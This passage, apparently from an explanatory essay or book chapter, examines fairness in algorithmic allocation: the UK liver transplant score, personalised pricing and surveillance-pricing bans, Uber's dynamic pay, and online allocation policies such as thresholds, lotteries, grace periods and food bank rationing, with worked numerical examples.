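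### Ten years of warnings

In November 2014, a working group recommended ranking patients by benefit. A patient group objected in 2015 that counting only five years would underestimate what younger people gained. It added that younger patients lose more years of life when they die, and that a long wait can deprive a young adult of a career or a family. The objection was correct, and it came three years before the launch. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect would be. A 2024 paper about the algorithm still discussed the five-year limit without mentioning its effect on the young. Public explanations focused on the facts used to calculate the score, but the problem was that it predicted benefit over only five years.

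Patients had little chance of discovering the problem. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned of the score by accident. She found that her doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and that she had no way to appeal. Doctors can ask a national panel to let a patient onto the list, but this is separate from the patient's priority on it. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and used it to see how age changed the result. The *Financial Times* published her story in November 2023.

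NHS Blood and Transplant then reviewed the scheme. In their joint statement of April 2025, the seven patient organisations asked it to look beyond five years, now that longer records existed, and to take quality of life into account. The review's draft recommendations followed in September. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, they included a need-based score that allowed for quality of life, an appeals process, extra points for patients with certain diagnoses, and a tool for people to calculate their own priority. The draft also recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable in the new scheme.

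The recommendation on age would help many younger patients, but it doesn't address the original mistake. If the waiting-list model ignored age, younger and older people with the same test results would have the same predicted survival without a transplant, and the main source of the gap in scores would disappear. Some older patients would then look less urgent than they are, and more of them might die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues dislike this remedy because removing a sensitive fact from the inputs often fails to correct a badly chosen target. They would rather collect better data or limit how far the age mix of recipients may change. A scheme that openly ranked people by need would not have to predict a lifetime's benefit, so the five-year limit would matter much less, but its designers would have to accept that some livers would go to people who gain fewer years from them.

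The review's conclusions have been slow to produce changes. Manas (2025) announced in the December 2025 *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. By then, statisticians were studying the likely effects of the recommendations. PSC Support had already complained that earlier changes to the scheme, which everyone had agreed, had not been made after more than five years. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in June 2026, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the way the scheme ranks patients on the non-emergency list. New rules for hearts, by contrast, are due within days. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December NHS Blood and Transplant promised children much higher priority for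 adult donors' hearts from the following week, after doctors and families protested that children waited five times as long as adults.

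## Prices and pay set by predicted response

The designers of the liver scheme counted too few years, but they were counting something patients want. A seller who maximises revenue is counting money that customers pay, so the policy with the best total can leave customers worse off as a group, as well as harming some of them individually. The seller also predicts how likely someone is to buy at each price, rather than how much a service would help them, as a planner does.

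### How a seller chooses prices

*Personalised pricing* means charging customers different prices for the same thing because of what the seller knows about them. In *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) describe the seller's task as choosing, for each customer, the price p that maximises

p × D(p | x),

where x is what the seller knows about the customer and D(p | x) is the predicted chance that such a customer buys at price p. A higher price brings in more from each sale but loses some sales. If serving one more customer costs nothing, the best price is the one at which a further 1% increase would lose 1% of buyers.

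Suppose two groups of equal size want a good. Values in the first group are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and values in the second from 0 to 2. People buy if the price is no higher than their value, and their *surplus* is their value minus the price. At a single price p below 1, a share 1 − p of the first group buys and a share 1 − p/2 of the second. Revenue per pair of customers, one from each group, is p(2 − 1.5p), which is highest at p = 2/3. A seller who can tell the groups apart charges the first group 1/2, which maximises p(1 − p), and the second group 1, which maximises p(1 − p/2).

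| | Single price | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price (first group, second group) | 0.667, 0.667 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| Share who buy (first, second) | 33%, 67% | 50%, 50% |
| Revenue per pair | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| First group's surplus | 0.056 | 0.125 |
| Second group's surplus | 0.444 | 0.250 |
| Total customer surplus | 0.500 | 0.375 |

The seller gains 0.083 per pair, but customers lose 0.125 overall. Separate prices fail even the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the seller and the first group together gain less than the second group loses. The number of sales stays the same, but people in the second group who value the good at between 0.67 and 1 no longer buy it, while people in the first group who value it at only 0.5 to 0.67 now do.

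The example also shows a conflict between two ideas of fairness. Kallus and Zhou distinguish *price parity*, where groups face the same prices on average, from *access parity*, where equal shares of each group buy. The single price achieves price parity, and the separate prices happen to achieve access parity. No single price can achieve both here as long as the good costs something and somebody buys it.

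### Who pays more

The customers who lose are those least likely to refuse a higher price, whether because they are rich, in urgent need or have nowhere else to go. The formula does not distinguish between these reasons. Kallus and Zhou note that the stationery chain Staples set prices according to where its competitors had shops, which meant higher prices in rural areas. They add that a lender may be able to raise interest rates for people with poor credit records without losing their business. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said that one ride-hailing company's app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home.

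The main argument for personalised pricing is that a single price can exclude poorer buyers altogether. Suppose the second group's values run from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 2. The best single price that serves both groups is 0.8, which brings in 0.8 per pair. But the seller can get 1.0 by charging 2, which is more than anyone in the first group will pay. If the seller can charge separate prices, the second group still pays 2 and the first group pays 1/2. Half the first group can now buy, revenue rises to 1.25 and nobody loses, so personalised pricing is a Pareto improvement in this market. It harms the second group in the original market, which differs only in that the two groups' values are closer together.

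### An experiment with employers

The website ZipRecruiter charges employers a monthly fee to help them find job applicants. Dubé and Misra ran two pricing experiments with the company in 2015, which they report in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022). In the first, 7,867 small firms reached the payment page and saw one of ten prices, from $19 to $399 a month, chosen at random. Doubling the usual price of $99 to $199 cut sales by only a quarter. Dubé and Misra used these results to predict each firm's chance of subscribing at any price, based on what it had told the website about its location, vacancies and staff benefits.

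| Pricing | Monthly price | Predicted share subscribing | Predicted revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | $99 | 25% | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 |
| Personalised, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 |

Personalised prices would be lower than the best single price for 63% of firms. But average customer surplus would fall by 25%, from about $95 to $71. This loss is roughly three times the company's gain. It would fall entirely on a minority of firms, mostly larger ones with full-time staff and good benefits. Small firms hiring part-time workers would be the most likely to gain.

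With prices capped at $499, customer surplus falls by only 2%, and the company keeps about two-fifths of the extra revenue from personalisation. Customers lose about $2 per firm and the company gains about $3, so the total rises. ZipRecruiter's managers wanted the cap partly to avoid annoying customers, but it also protected the firms that would have lost the most without it.

In the second experiment, new firms saw a price of $99, a price of $249 or a personalised price of up to $499. Personalised pricing brought in $41.59 per firm, and the $249 price brought in $37.79. Both figures were close to the predictions, but the difference between them narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

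Whether most firms gained depends on the baseline price. Every personalised price in the first analysis was above the old price of $99, so no firm gained compared with that. Dubé and Misra chose $327 as the baseline because a company that had studied its market would eventually charge about that much. But ZipRecruiter raised its price to $249, and compared with that, capped personalised prices lowered customer surplus by 11%.

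A planner who cares about inequality might still approve of personalised prices. The geometric mean of customers' surpluses, which ranks outcomes in the same order as Nash welfare, was 1% higher even under uncapped personalised prices than under a single price of $327. But Dubé and Misra found that it was 1% lower under the capped prices than at $249.

CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, cites this research as evidence that more than 60% of "individual consumers" pay less under personalised pricing, mainly shoppers on tighter budgets or with less urgent needs. But the customers in the study were firms, and only about one in eight would have subscribed. The 60% figure also depends on the $327 baseline. CCIA argues more convincingly that rivals who can identify a company's customers can offer them discounts, and the company may have to cut its own prices to keep them. Dubé and Misra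 expected no reaction from rivals, so their results don't test this.

Limiting the data that sellers can use would not necessarily help customers either. Dubé and Misra tried 62 combinations of information about the firms. All of them left customers with less total surplus than the single price of $327, but using more information did not always increase the loss. Pricing on staff benefits alone left customers almost $1 worse off per firm than pricing on benefits, company type and number of vacancies.

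### Prices for vaccines and small loans

The case for personalised prices is stronger when the seller wants as many people as possible to have the good. Kallus and Zhou reanalysed a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would pay for a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, at a random price from 100 to 1,000 kronor. At the single price that maximised revenue, 24.2% of people on low incomes were predicted to buy the vaccine. Personalised prices raised this to 27.5% and increased revenue by about 2%. Each extra vaccination might also be worth more to people with little other access to health care, so Kallus and Zhou suggest that personalised prices could improve access, welfare and revenue all at once.

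The revenue estimates need some caution, however, because the gains are small and the survey recorded what people said they would do, not what they bought. It is also puzzling that charging one price to people on low incomes and another to everyone else apparently brought in 10% *less* than the single price, since a seller could match the single-price revenue by setting both prices to that level.

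Kallus and Zhou also used data from a lender that had varied its interest rates at random. They estimated that personalised rates would raise revenue and lead more women and people on low incomes to borrow. Borrowers on higher incomes would pay more, and fewer of them would take loans. Whether a personalised price is good for any of these people depends on why the seller wants them as customers. A health service may want to reach someone who would otherwise go unvaccinated, but a lender may have noticed that someone has no other way to borrow.

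### Who gets the trip

Ride-hailing companies set fares and also allocate trips to drivers. In simulations of profit-maximising companies, *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (2019) found that drivers who performed identically often had vastly different incomes, and that small changes in the system could greatly alter the distribution of income. A company that considers only total profit has no reason to reduce these differences.

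Drivers can also lose income because of passengers' prejudices. *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (Xu and Xu, 2020) studies cases where passengers are more likely to cancel on some drivers, for example because of race or gender. Suppose passengers accept driver A 90% of the time and driver B 60%, and the company can offer each request to only one of them. To complete the most trips, it offers every request to A, and B earns nothing. To give both the same expected income, it must offer 40% of requests to A and 60% to B. Each then completes 36 trips per hundred requests, for a total of 72 instead of 90. This 20% loss is the price of fairness. Xu and Xu developed matching algorithms that let a company choose a balance between the two aims, with proven limits on how far each can fall short.

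A company could also leave the matching alone and redistribute drivers' income. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (Raman, Shah and Dickerson, 2021) tested this on New York taxi data. Drivers kept a fixed fraction of their earnings and paid the rest into a common pool. For some fractions, most drivers ended up with close to their *Shapley value*, which is the amount a driver adds to the total, averaged over every order in which drivers could join. Drivers still had a reason to seek out valuable trips, and the company's profit was unaffected.

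### What the driver is paid

Individually set pay works like personalised pricing, except that the company is the buyer. If a passenger pays f and the driver gets w, the company chooses w to maximise (f − w) multiplied by the chance that this driver accepts. Suppose the fare is £20. One driver's lowest acceptable pay is equally likely to be anything from £4 to £20, and another's anything from £10 to £20. If the company can't offer the trip to anyone else, it does best by offering the first driver £12 or the second £15 for the same trip, so the driver who is less able to refuse low pay gets the lower offer.

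Uber has not published its formula, so outsiders can't tell how closely the formula follows this logic. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, quote Uber's chief executive telling investors that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. This doesn't prove that two drivers would see different pay for the same trip.

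Binns and colleagues at Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. They collected records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024, using the drivers' legal right to obtain their own data. Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and take a fixed cut, first 20% and then 25%. In 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately.

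In the year after the change, average inflation-adjusted pay per hour logged in, before costs such as fuel, fell from £22.20 to £19.06. Of 114 drivers with records for every month of the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and they did not differ clearly in experience or hours worked. The drivers who earned more had accepted a somewhat larger share of the trips they were offered.

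Uber's average cut per trip was still 25%, but the median rose to 29%. Uber took over 50% on some trips and made a loss on others. Its cut was generally larger on more expensive trips, so it could take more money without raising its average percentage. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £13 instead of the £10 it would get from a flat 25%. Binns and colleagues calculated that Uber's revenue after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour a driver was on a trip.

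Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures and that some claims were "totally false". According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company said that drivers see what they will earn before accepting a trip and get a weekly breakdown, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. A stable average is consistent with the finding that the average cut did not change, but it doesn't address the finding that Uber takes more from expensive trips.

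The study is weaker evidence that dynamic pricing lowered hourly pay. Pay fell by 14% per hour logged in, but by only 3% per hour spent carrying passengers or going to collect them, so most of the fall came from longer waits between trips. Drivers blamed the waits on an influx of new recruits, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. The 258 drivers had also chosen to request their data through a campaigning group, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most.

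Worker Info Exchange International has filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, according to Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. The organisation alleges that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The drivers argue that Uber's pay system lowers their earnings and breaks privacy law, as Booth (2026) reports in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

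### Disclosure laws and bans

Since 10 November 2025, New York State has required businesses that set prices with consumers' personal data to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", as Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* explains. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation without proving that anyone was harmed, according to Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*. A federal court rejected a free-speech challenge because the notice was "plainly factual", as The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* recounts. The law does not forbid personalised prices, and it exempts some businesses, including insurers.

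The notice helps customers only a little. In the worked example, both groups would see the same notice, although one pays less than the single price and the other pays more. To tell whether they have lost out, customers need to know what other people paid or what the price would have been without their data.

Other governments have gone further and banned what critics call surveillance pricing. Smalley reports that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already had bans by 13 November 2026, and that Seattle's became law in October. New York City Council passed its own on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, and EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* urged the mayor to sign it. New York State's legislature voted for a statewide ban in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had yet to sign it by mid-November. In October the Federal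 Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

A ban would help the second group in the original example at the first group's expense. In the version with more widely spread values, it would shut out the first group and help nobody. New York City's bill reduces this danger by allowing genuine, transparent discounts, including those for students and veterans. If the first group were students, a seller could charge the same prices as before by advertising a price of 1 and offering students half off. The bill would still stop a seller from secretly charging one student more than another because of their search histories.

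## When people arrive one at a time

Airlines, hospitals and housing agencies often have to accept or refuse each person before they know who else will come. Computer scientists call such problems *online*, whether or not they involve the internet. The planner has to compare the value of serving each person now with the expected value of keeping the resource for later. The value of keeping it falls as time runs out and rises as stock runs low, so the policy with the best expected total serves a person only if the value of doing so exceeds a threshold that changes over time. Two people whom it would be equally valuable to serve can therefore get different answers only because they came at different times.

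### One unit and three arrivals

Suppose a planner has one unit and expects three people. The unit's value to each person is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The planner can find the best thresholds by working backwards. If the unit is still there when the third person arrives, the planner should hand it over whatever that person's value, because it will be useless afterwards. The third person's value is 0.5 on average, so the second person should get the unit only if their value is above 0.5. That happens half the time, and their value then averages 0.75. The other half of the time, the unit goes to the third person. Keeping the unit past the first person is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625 on average, so the first person should get it only if their value is above 0.625.

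The chance that a person whose value is 0.55 gets the unit depends on when they arrive. If they come first, they get nothing. If they come second, they get the unit as long as the first person's value was below 0.625, so their chance is 0.625. If they come third, the second person's value must also have been below 0.5, so their chance is 0.3125.

The best position to arrive in depends on the person's value. Someone worth 0.9 is certain to get the unit if they come first, and in any other position they have the same chance as the person worth 0.55. Someone worth 0.3 can get the unit only if they come last. Arsenis and Kleinberg (2022), in *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities*, describe the same pattern in job interviews, where strong candidates do better early in the season and weak ones do better late.

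A constant threshold solves only part of the problem. The best constant threshold here is about 0.46. The person worth 0.55 now passes it in any position, but the unit is more likely to have gone by the time they arrive, so their chance of getting it is 1 if they come first, 0.46 if second and 0.21 if third. The Los Angeles housing policy also keeps its prices fixed, but avoids this difficulty because people can queue.

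### An equal chance in any position

Arsenis and Kleinberg define two kinds of fairness for selecting among people who arrive one at a time. Under *time-independent fairness*, the chance of selecting a particular person with a given value doesn't depend on the order in which people arrive. Under *identity-independent fairness*, the chance may depend on a person's value but not on who they are.

They illustrate identity-independent fairness with one driver and two passengers. Suppose Odysseus asks for a ride every day and Penelope asks once a week. If the company tosses a coin whenever both ask, Penelope misses half her rides and Odysseus misses only one in fourteen. To give their requests the same chance, the company must choose Penelope seven times out of eight when both ask. Each then misses one ride in eight.

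A planner can achieve time-independent fairness by using a lottery whose odds rise with each arrival. In the three-person example, the best such policy considers only people whose value is at least 0.38. If the first person to arrive qualifies, they get the unit with probability 0.45. If the unit is still available, the second person gets it with probability 0.62 if they qualify, and the third gets it for certain if they qualify. The rising odds exactly offset the growing risk that the unit has gone, so everyone who qualifies has a 45% chance, whatever their position.

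The table shows the chances of the person worth 0.55 under several policies:

| Policy | If first | If second | If third | Average value produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving thresholds | 0 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.695 |
| Best constant threshold | 1 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.659 |
| Equal chance for everyone worth at least 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.573 |
| Lottery among all three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.500 |
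| First come, first served | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Here, requiring time-independent fairness lowers the total by about 18% from the best achievable and changes who benefits. The person worth 0.55 gains, since their chance under moving thresholds averages only 0.31 over the three positions. The average chance of the person worth 0.9 falls from 0.65 to 0.45. The person worth 0.3 previously had a chance only if they came last, and now has none.

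Arsenis and Kleinberg measure the loss in general by comparing policies with a "prophet" who sees everyone's value before choosing. They prove that a planner who knows how likely each value is can satisfy both kinds of fairness at once and still expect at least half of what the prophet gets. No policy can guarantee more than half, even without any fairness requirement. For example, suppose choosing the first person is certain to yield 1, while choosing the second yields 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The prophet expects almost 2, but the planner expects 1 whichever person they choose.

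Fairness therefore doesn't lower the worst-case guarantee. But a planner who could have done better than the guarantee may still lose up to half of the total. Suppose the first person is certainly worth 1, and the second is worth 1 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. Without the fairness requirement, the planner would sensibly serve the first person and produce 1. Under identity-independent fairness, both people must have the same chance of being served when they are worth 1, so the planner has to keep the unit half the time for the second person, who will almost certainly have no use for it.

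Unused units are hard to avoid under these requirements. In the three-person example, the unit goes unused 17% of the time. If the planner must always give it to somebody, the last person has to receive it whenever it is still available, regardless of their value. A person's chance cannot depend on their position, so it cannot depend on their value in any other position either. The planner can then do no better than a lottery, and Arsenis and Kleinberg show that a lottery's total can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the prophet's. Equal treatment over time is therefore a poor fit for donor organs, because an agency would find it very hard to defend leaving a usable organ unused.

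It also requires some knowledge of who is likely to come. With two past observations for each person, a policy can satisfy both requirements and achieve at least a ninth of the prophet's total. *Online Allocation with Multi-Class Arrivals* (Zargari, Nekouyan Jazi and colleagues, 2025) cites a later proof that, without such knowledge, no algorithm of any practical value can guarantee time-independent fairness when filling a limited capacity with requests of different sizes.

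### Ties between equally good policies

Some people lose out even though their loss doesn't increase the total. Suppose two types of customer arrive in equal numbers and pay the same, and a seller has enough stock for half of them. Any policy that uses all the stock earns the same revenue, including one that serves half of each type. But the *simplex method*, a standard way to solve such problems, searches only the corners of the set of possible solutions. Here the best corners serve everyone of one type and nobody of the other, so software that uses this method leaves out a whole type of customer only because of how it searches.

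*Fairer LP-based Online Allocation via Analytical Center* (Chen, Li and Ye, 2021) describes a hospital that wants to keep its emergency operating rooms busy and has more patients than it can treat. Some need short operations and others long ones. The hospital could fill every hour with short operations. It could also do only short operations in the first half of the year and only long ones in the second. The two groups would get equal hours, but anyone who needed a long operation in March would not get one. Chen and colleagues would prefer the hospital to accept patients from both groups all year, in proportion to how often each group's patients arrive.

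Their remedy is to choose the *analytic centre* of the best solutions, which is roughly the point farthest from all the edges. More exactly, it maximises the product of the distances to the limits that still leave some room. For the two types of customer, this means accepting each with probability one half. One of Chen and colleagues' examples has three types of order and two scarce resources. One corner solution accepts two-thirds of each of the first two types and none of the third, while the other accepts half of the third and none of the first two. The centre accepts 37% of each of the first two types and 22% of the third, for the same revenue.

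The planner doesn't know the arrival rates at the start and has to estimate them along the way. Chen and colleagues therefore measure unfairness by adding up, over all T arrivals, the squared distance between the acceptance probabilities in use and those at the true centre:

unfairness = E[Σₜ ‖yₜ − y\*‖²].

Their algorithm keeps this sum on the order of log T, so the average unfairness per arrival shrinks towards zero as T grows. Its *regret*, the expected shortfall from the best total that a planner who knew the arrival rates could plan for, stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs.

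To get these results, Chen and colleagues' algorithm also has to ignore leftovers of plentiful resources. Otherwise, as leftovers pile up, people who arrive late may benefit from a looser limit than people who came early. In a simulation without this correction, unfairness grew in proportion to T.

Over short periods, the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the bound on unfairness also grows with the ninth power of the number of customer types. With ten types, that factor is a billion. Chen and colleagues think the factor could be much smaller.

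The analytic centre also depends on how the planner sorts people into types. In the two-type example, if there is stock for a quarter of the customers, the policy at the centre accepts 25% of each type. If the planner splits the second type into halves that differ only in name, the policy accepts about 20% of the first type and 30% of each of the two new types. Using the analytic centre prevents a policy from shutting out a whole type by accident, but someone still has to justify the choice of types.

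### When a tiny difference decides

Choosing among tied solutions doesn't help when one solution is slightly better. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of refugees arriving in groups, with half the places in a city where jobs are easy to find and half in a remote area. Suppose one type of refugee has a 70% chance of work in the city and 30% in the remote area, while another has 69% and 31%. To maximize total employment, the planner sends everyone of the first type to the city and everyone of the second to the remote area, so people with almost the same prospects end up with chances of 70% and 31%. If the planner draws lots instead, everyone has about a 50% chance, and the average falls only from 50.5% to 50%.

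En and colleagues require that similar people be treated similarly. Within a batch of arrivals, the gap between two people's expected results, multiplied by a strictness factor γ, may not exceed a measure of how different the two people are. Their algorithm sets a penalty for using each scarce resource, finds the best lottery that meets this requirement for the batch, and then adjusts the penalties according to how fast the resources are running out. Its expected regret, meaning its expected shortfall compared with the best fair policy, grows no faster than the square root of the number of batches. With four times as many batches, the limit on the total shortfall doubles, so the limit on the average shortfall per batch halves.

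They tested it on survey records of 3,674 refugee families at six sites in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia, with a model's predictions of who would find work at each site. If a planner knew all the arrivals in advance, the requirement with γ = 1 would cost less than 2% of the total. The cost was higher when families arrived in batches:

| Online policy | Predicted total | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 2,584 | – |
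| γ = 0.5 | 2,396 | 7% |
| γ = 1 | 2,376 | 8% |
| γ = 2 | 2,234 | 14% |
| γ = 4 | 1,946 | 25% |

In return, the fair algorithm avoided the worst results. Without the fairness requirement, a significant number of families had almost no chance of work, and about a quarter of the pairs that En and colleagues compared broke the γ = 1 standard.

The protection applies only among families in the same batch, so a near-identical family that arrives a week later may have quite different chances. It also applies only before the draw, so two similar families may face the same lottery and end up with one in a capital city and the other in a refugee camp.

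A stricter rule may not help anyone, because a planner can always satisfy it by cutting everyone's chances in the same proportion. En and colleagues use this proportional cut to prove that the fair total never falls below a fixed fraction divided by γ.

### First come, first served

Serving people in order of arrival requires no predictions, thresholds or prices. Anyone can check whether an agency has kept to the rule, and nothing goes unused while somebody wants it. But no other policy makes a person's outcome depend more on when they arrive. In the three-person example, the first arrival gets the unit and the others have no chance, whatever their values.

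How well first come, first served protects people depends on how they arrive. *Group-level Fairness Maximization in Online Bipartite Matching* (2020) compares the rule with an allocator who sees everyone before choosing. Suppose a supplier has b places a day and requests come at random at a steady rate. On days with b requests or fewer, both serve everyone. On days with k requests, where k is larger than b, the allocator can give each person a chance of b/k, while first come, first served gives nothing to people at the back of the queue. With one place and an average of one request a day, the allocator can guarantee everyone an 85% chance, and first come, first served can guarantee 74%, about 86% as much. The gap narrows as the number of places grows.

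*Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites another result from the same research, that first come, first served is the best online policy for the group with the lowest rate of service when there is one supplier and arrivals are steady. This makes sense, since each group is then as likely to come early as late, and the rule wastes nothing.

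The argument fails if one group tends to come later. Suppose a charity has 100 food boxes, and 100 people can come in the morning while another 100 work until five. First come, first served gives every box to the morning group. Averbakh and colleagues note that marginalised people often can't submit requests quickly or at a good time. The rule favours people with free time, a reliable phone or early news of what is on offer, none of which shows greater need.

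The cut-off is also abrupt, since the last person served and the first refused may have arrived a minute apart. In *Grace Period is All You Need*, Jaillet, Podimata and Zhou (2024) surveyed shoppers, who were less inclined to buy from a store that treated similar customers differently and minded recent differences more than old ones. The researchers therefore limit the chance that two similar customers get different answers to α times the distance between them in the queue.

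The seller achieves this with a *grace period* when stock runs low. If the previous customer of the same type got the item, the next one gets it with probability 1 − α. After the first refusal, the seller refuses everyone else of that type. The period has to start early enough that stock is unlikely to run out before the first refusal. With one type of customer and an α of 5%, it has to start when 90 units remain for the seller to be 99% sure that stock will last. On average, the seller sells only 19 of those units and keeps 71.

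That would be a serious problem for a hotel with 100 rooms but trivial for a seller of 100,000 tickets. Jaillet and colleagues' claim of no revenue loss applies to large sellers, because the number of units held back grows only with the logarithm of the stock. They prove similar results for several standard airline booking methods, some of which treat consecutive customers less consistently than a queue does. For example, if an airline accepts each request for a cheap seat with probability one half, two consecutive customers get different answers half the time.

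Adding a grace period to a simple queue doesn't improve any customer's chance of being served. Everyone the queue would have refused still goes without, and so do some people it would have served. The grace period only makes the refusals less jarring. Jaillet and colleagues point out that a policy that accepts two customers with probability 0.1 each creates less envy than one that accepts them with probability 0.5 each. Reducing envy is a reasonable aim for a shop that wants people to come back, but it is a strange reason to refuse somebody a hospital bed.

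### Rationing by a food bank

A food bank's van visits sites in turn, and the driver learns how much each needs only on arrival. Food left at one site is not available to the next. Lien, Iravani and Smilowitz studied this problem in *Sequential Resource Allocation for Nonprofit Operations* (2014), aiming to maximise the expected value of the lowest *fill rate*, the share of a site's need that the delivery meets. This objective can leave one site permanently badly served, even though it seems to protect whichever site does worst.

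Suppose a van carries ten boxes for two pantries. The first pantry always needs ten. The second needs one on 60% of days and ten on the rest. If the driver leaves five boxes at the first pantry, the lowest fill rate is always 50%. If the driver leaves nine, the lowest fill rate is 90% on quiet days and 10% on busy ones, an average of 58%. Leaving nine every day therefore scores higher on the objective, but over time the first pantry receives 90% of what it needs and the second receives 22%.

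Averbakh and colleagues make a related objection to averaging each group's own fill rate, as some later researchers do. If a group counts as fully served on days when it needs nothing, a policy can ignore a group that asks for 100 boxes once every 100 days and still score 99% for it. Averbakh and colleagues instead compare a group's expected deliveries with its expected need. In the van example, the driver would leave an average of about 5.3 boxes at the first pantry, and over time each pantry would get 53% of what it needs. However, about a fifth of the food would come back on the van. If it keeps until tomorrow, little is lost, but if it spoils, some of the food held back for the second pantry is thrown away.

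Averbakh and colleagues calculate how large a share of its need a planner can promise every group when supplies come in whole units. The answer depends on R, the total expected need divided by the stock. (They also allow for priority weights, so that a group at higher risk can have a larger promise.) With a single unit, the reasoning is short. The planner wants each request to have a chance α of success. By the time the last request comes, earlier ones have used up the unit with probability at most αR, so it remains with probability at least 1 − αR. The promise is safe if α ≤ 1 − αR, which gives

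α = 1/(1 + R).

The planner keeps the promise by turning away some early requests so that later ones have the same chance, as in the three-person lottery. Averbakh and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for any number of units and that no policy can guarantee more for every pattern of arrivals.

If requests are equally likely at all times, a planner can raise the promise to at least (1 − e⁻ᴿ)/R, where R is expected need divided by stock. When expected need equals the stock, the planner can promise 63% instead of 50%. When it is twice the stock, the planner can promise 43% instead of 33%. The promise is lower without this assumption because the planner has to protect groups that come late.

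Both promises depend on the planner being willing to meet a request in part, for example by giving a family two boxes when it asks for six and only two are left. Averbakh and colleagues show that a policy which either meets a request in full or refuses it can't match either figure. The promises can therefore apply to food boxes but not to hospital beds, which can't be split. They also hold only for groups and only on average over many days, so they suit a daily food delivery better than a single emergency.

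### Shares for groups when nothing is known

Averbakh and colleagues' planner knows how likely each group is to ask for something at each time, while Zargari and colleagues' planner knows only which groups exist and the range of possible values in each, from 1 to θⱼ for group j.

For a single group, the best threshold policy guarantees at least 1/(1 + ln θ) of the total value that perfect foresight would produce. If there are several groups and the planner uses one threshold for everyone, a group with low values might get nothing. To address this, Zargari and colleagues reserve part of the stock for each group, with its own rising threshold, and put the rest in a common pool where everyone competes. The size of the pool determines the balance between fairness to groups and total value.

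In one of their examples, values go up to 2 in one group and 100 in the other. With no reserves, the planner can guarantee 18% of the total that perfect foresight would achieve. With the fairest reserves, which leave nothing in the pool, the guarantee is 14%. These reserves give the first group 23% of the stock and the second 77%, because the planner needs more stock to be able to wait for high values in a group where they vary a lot. Zargari and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on this trade-off. Both guarantees are for the worst possible sequence of arrivals, and results on an ordinary day would usually be much better.

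A simpler policy promises each group a fixed quantity and gives it to the first members who ask. Zargari and colleagues tested both approaches on choosing which Wikipedia pages in English, French and Japanese to keep in fast storage. Some of the threshold policies divided the space among the languages about as evenly as equal quotas did. One of these also produced a much higher total than the quotas, because it didn't fill each language's space with whichever pages came first.

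Zargari and colleagues describe their work as a trade-off between group fairness and "individual welfare", by which they mean the total over all individuals. Their reserves don't protect any particular person. As a group uses up its reserve, its threshold rises, so a member who would have qualified earlier may fall short later with the same value.

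## Repeated selection and learning by trial

A health programme that makes weekly calls chooses among the same people each time, whereas a traveller who misses a cheap seat may never deal with that airline again. A policy that maximises the total often picks the same people every week, even though repetition ought to make fairness easier, since anyone who misses a call this week could have one next week. The policy never, or almost never, selects the others, which researchers call *starvation*.

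### Choosing whom to call each week

Researchers model such programmes as *restless multi-armed bandits*. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and has to decide which arms to pull. In a health programme, each person is an arm and a call is a pull. The bandit is called restless because people change whether or not anyone calls them.

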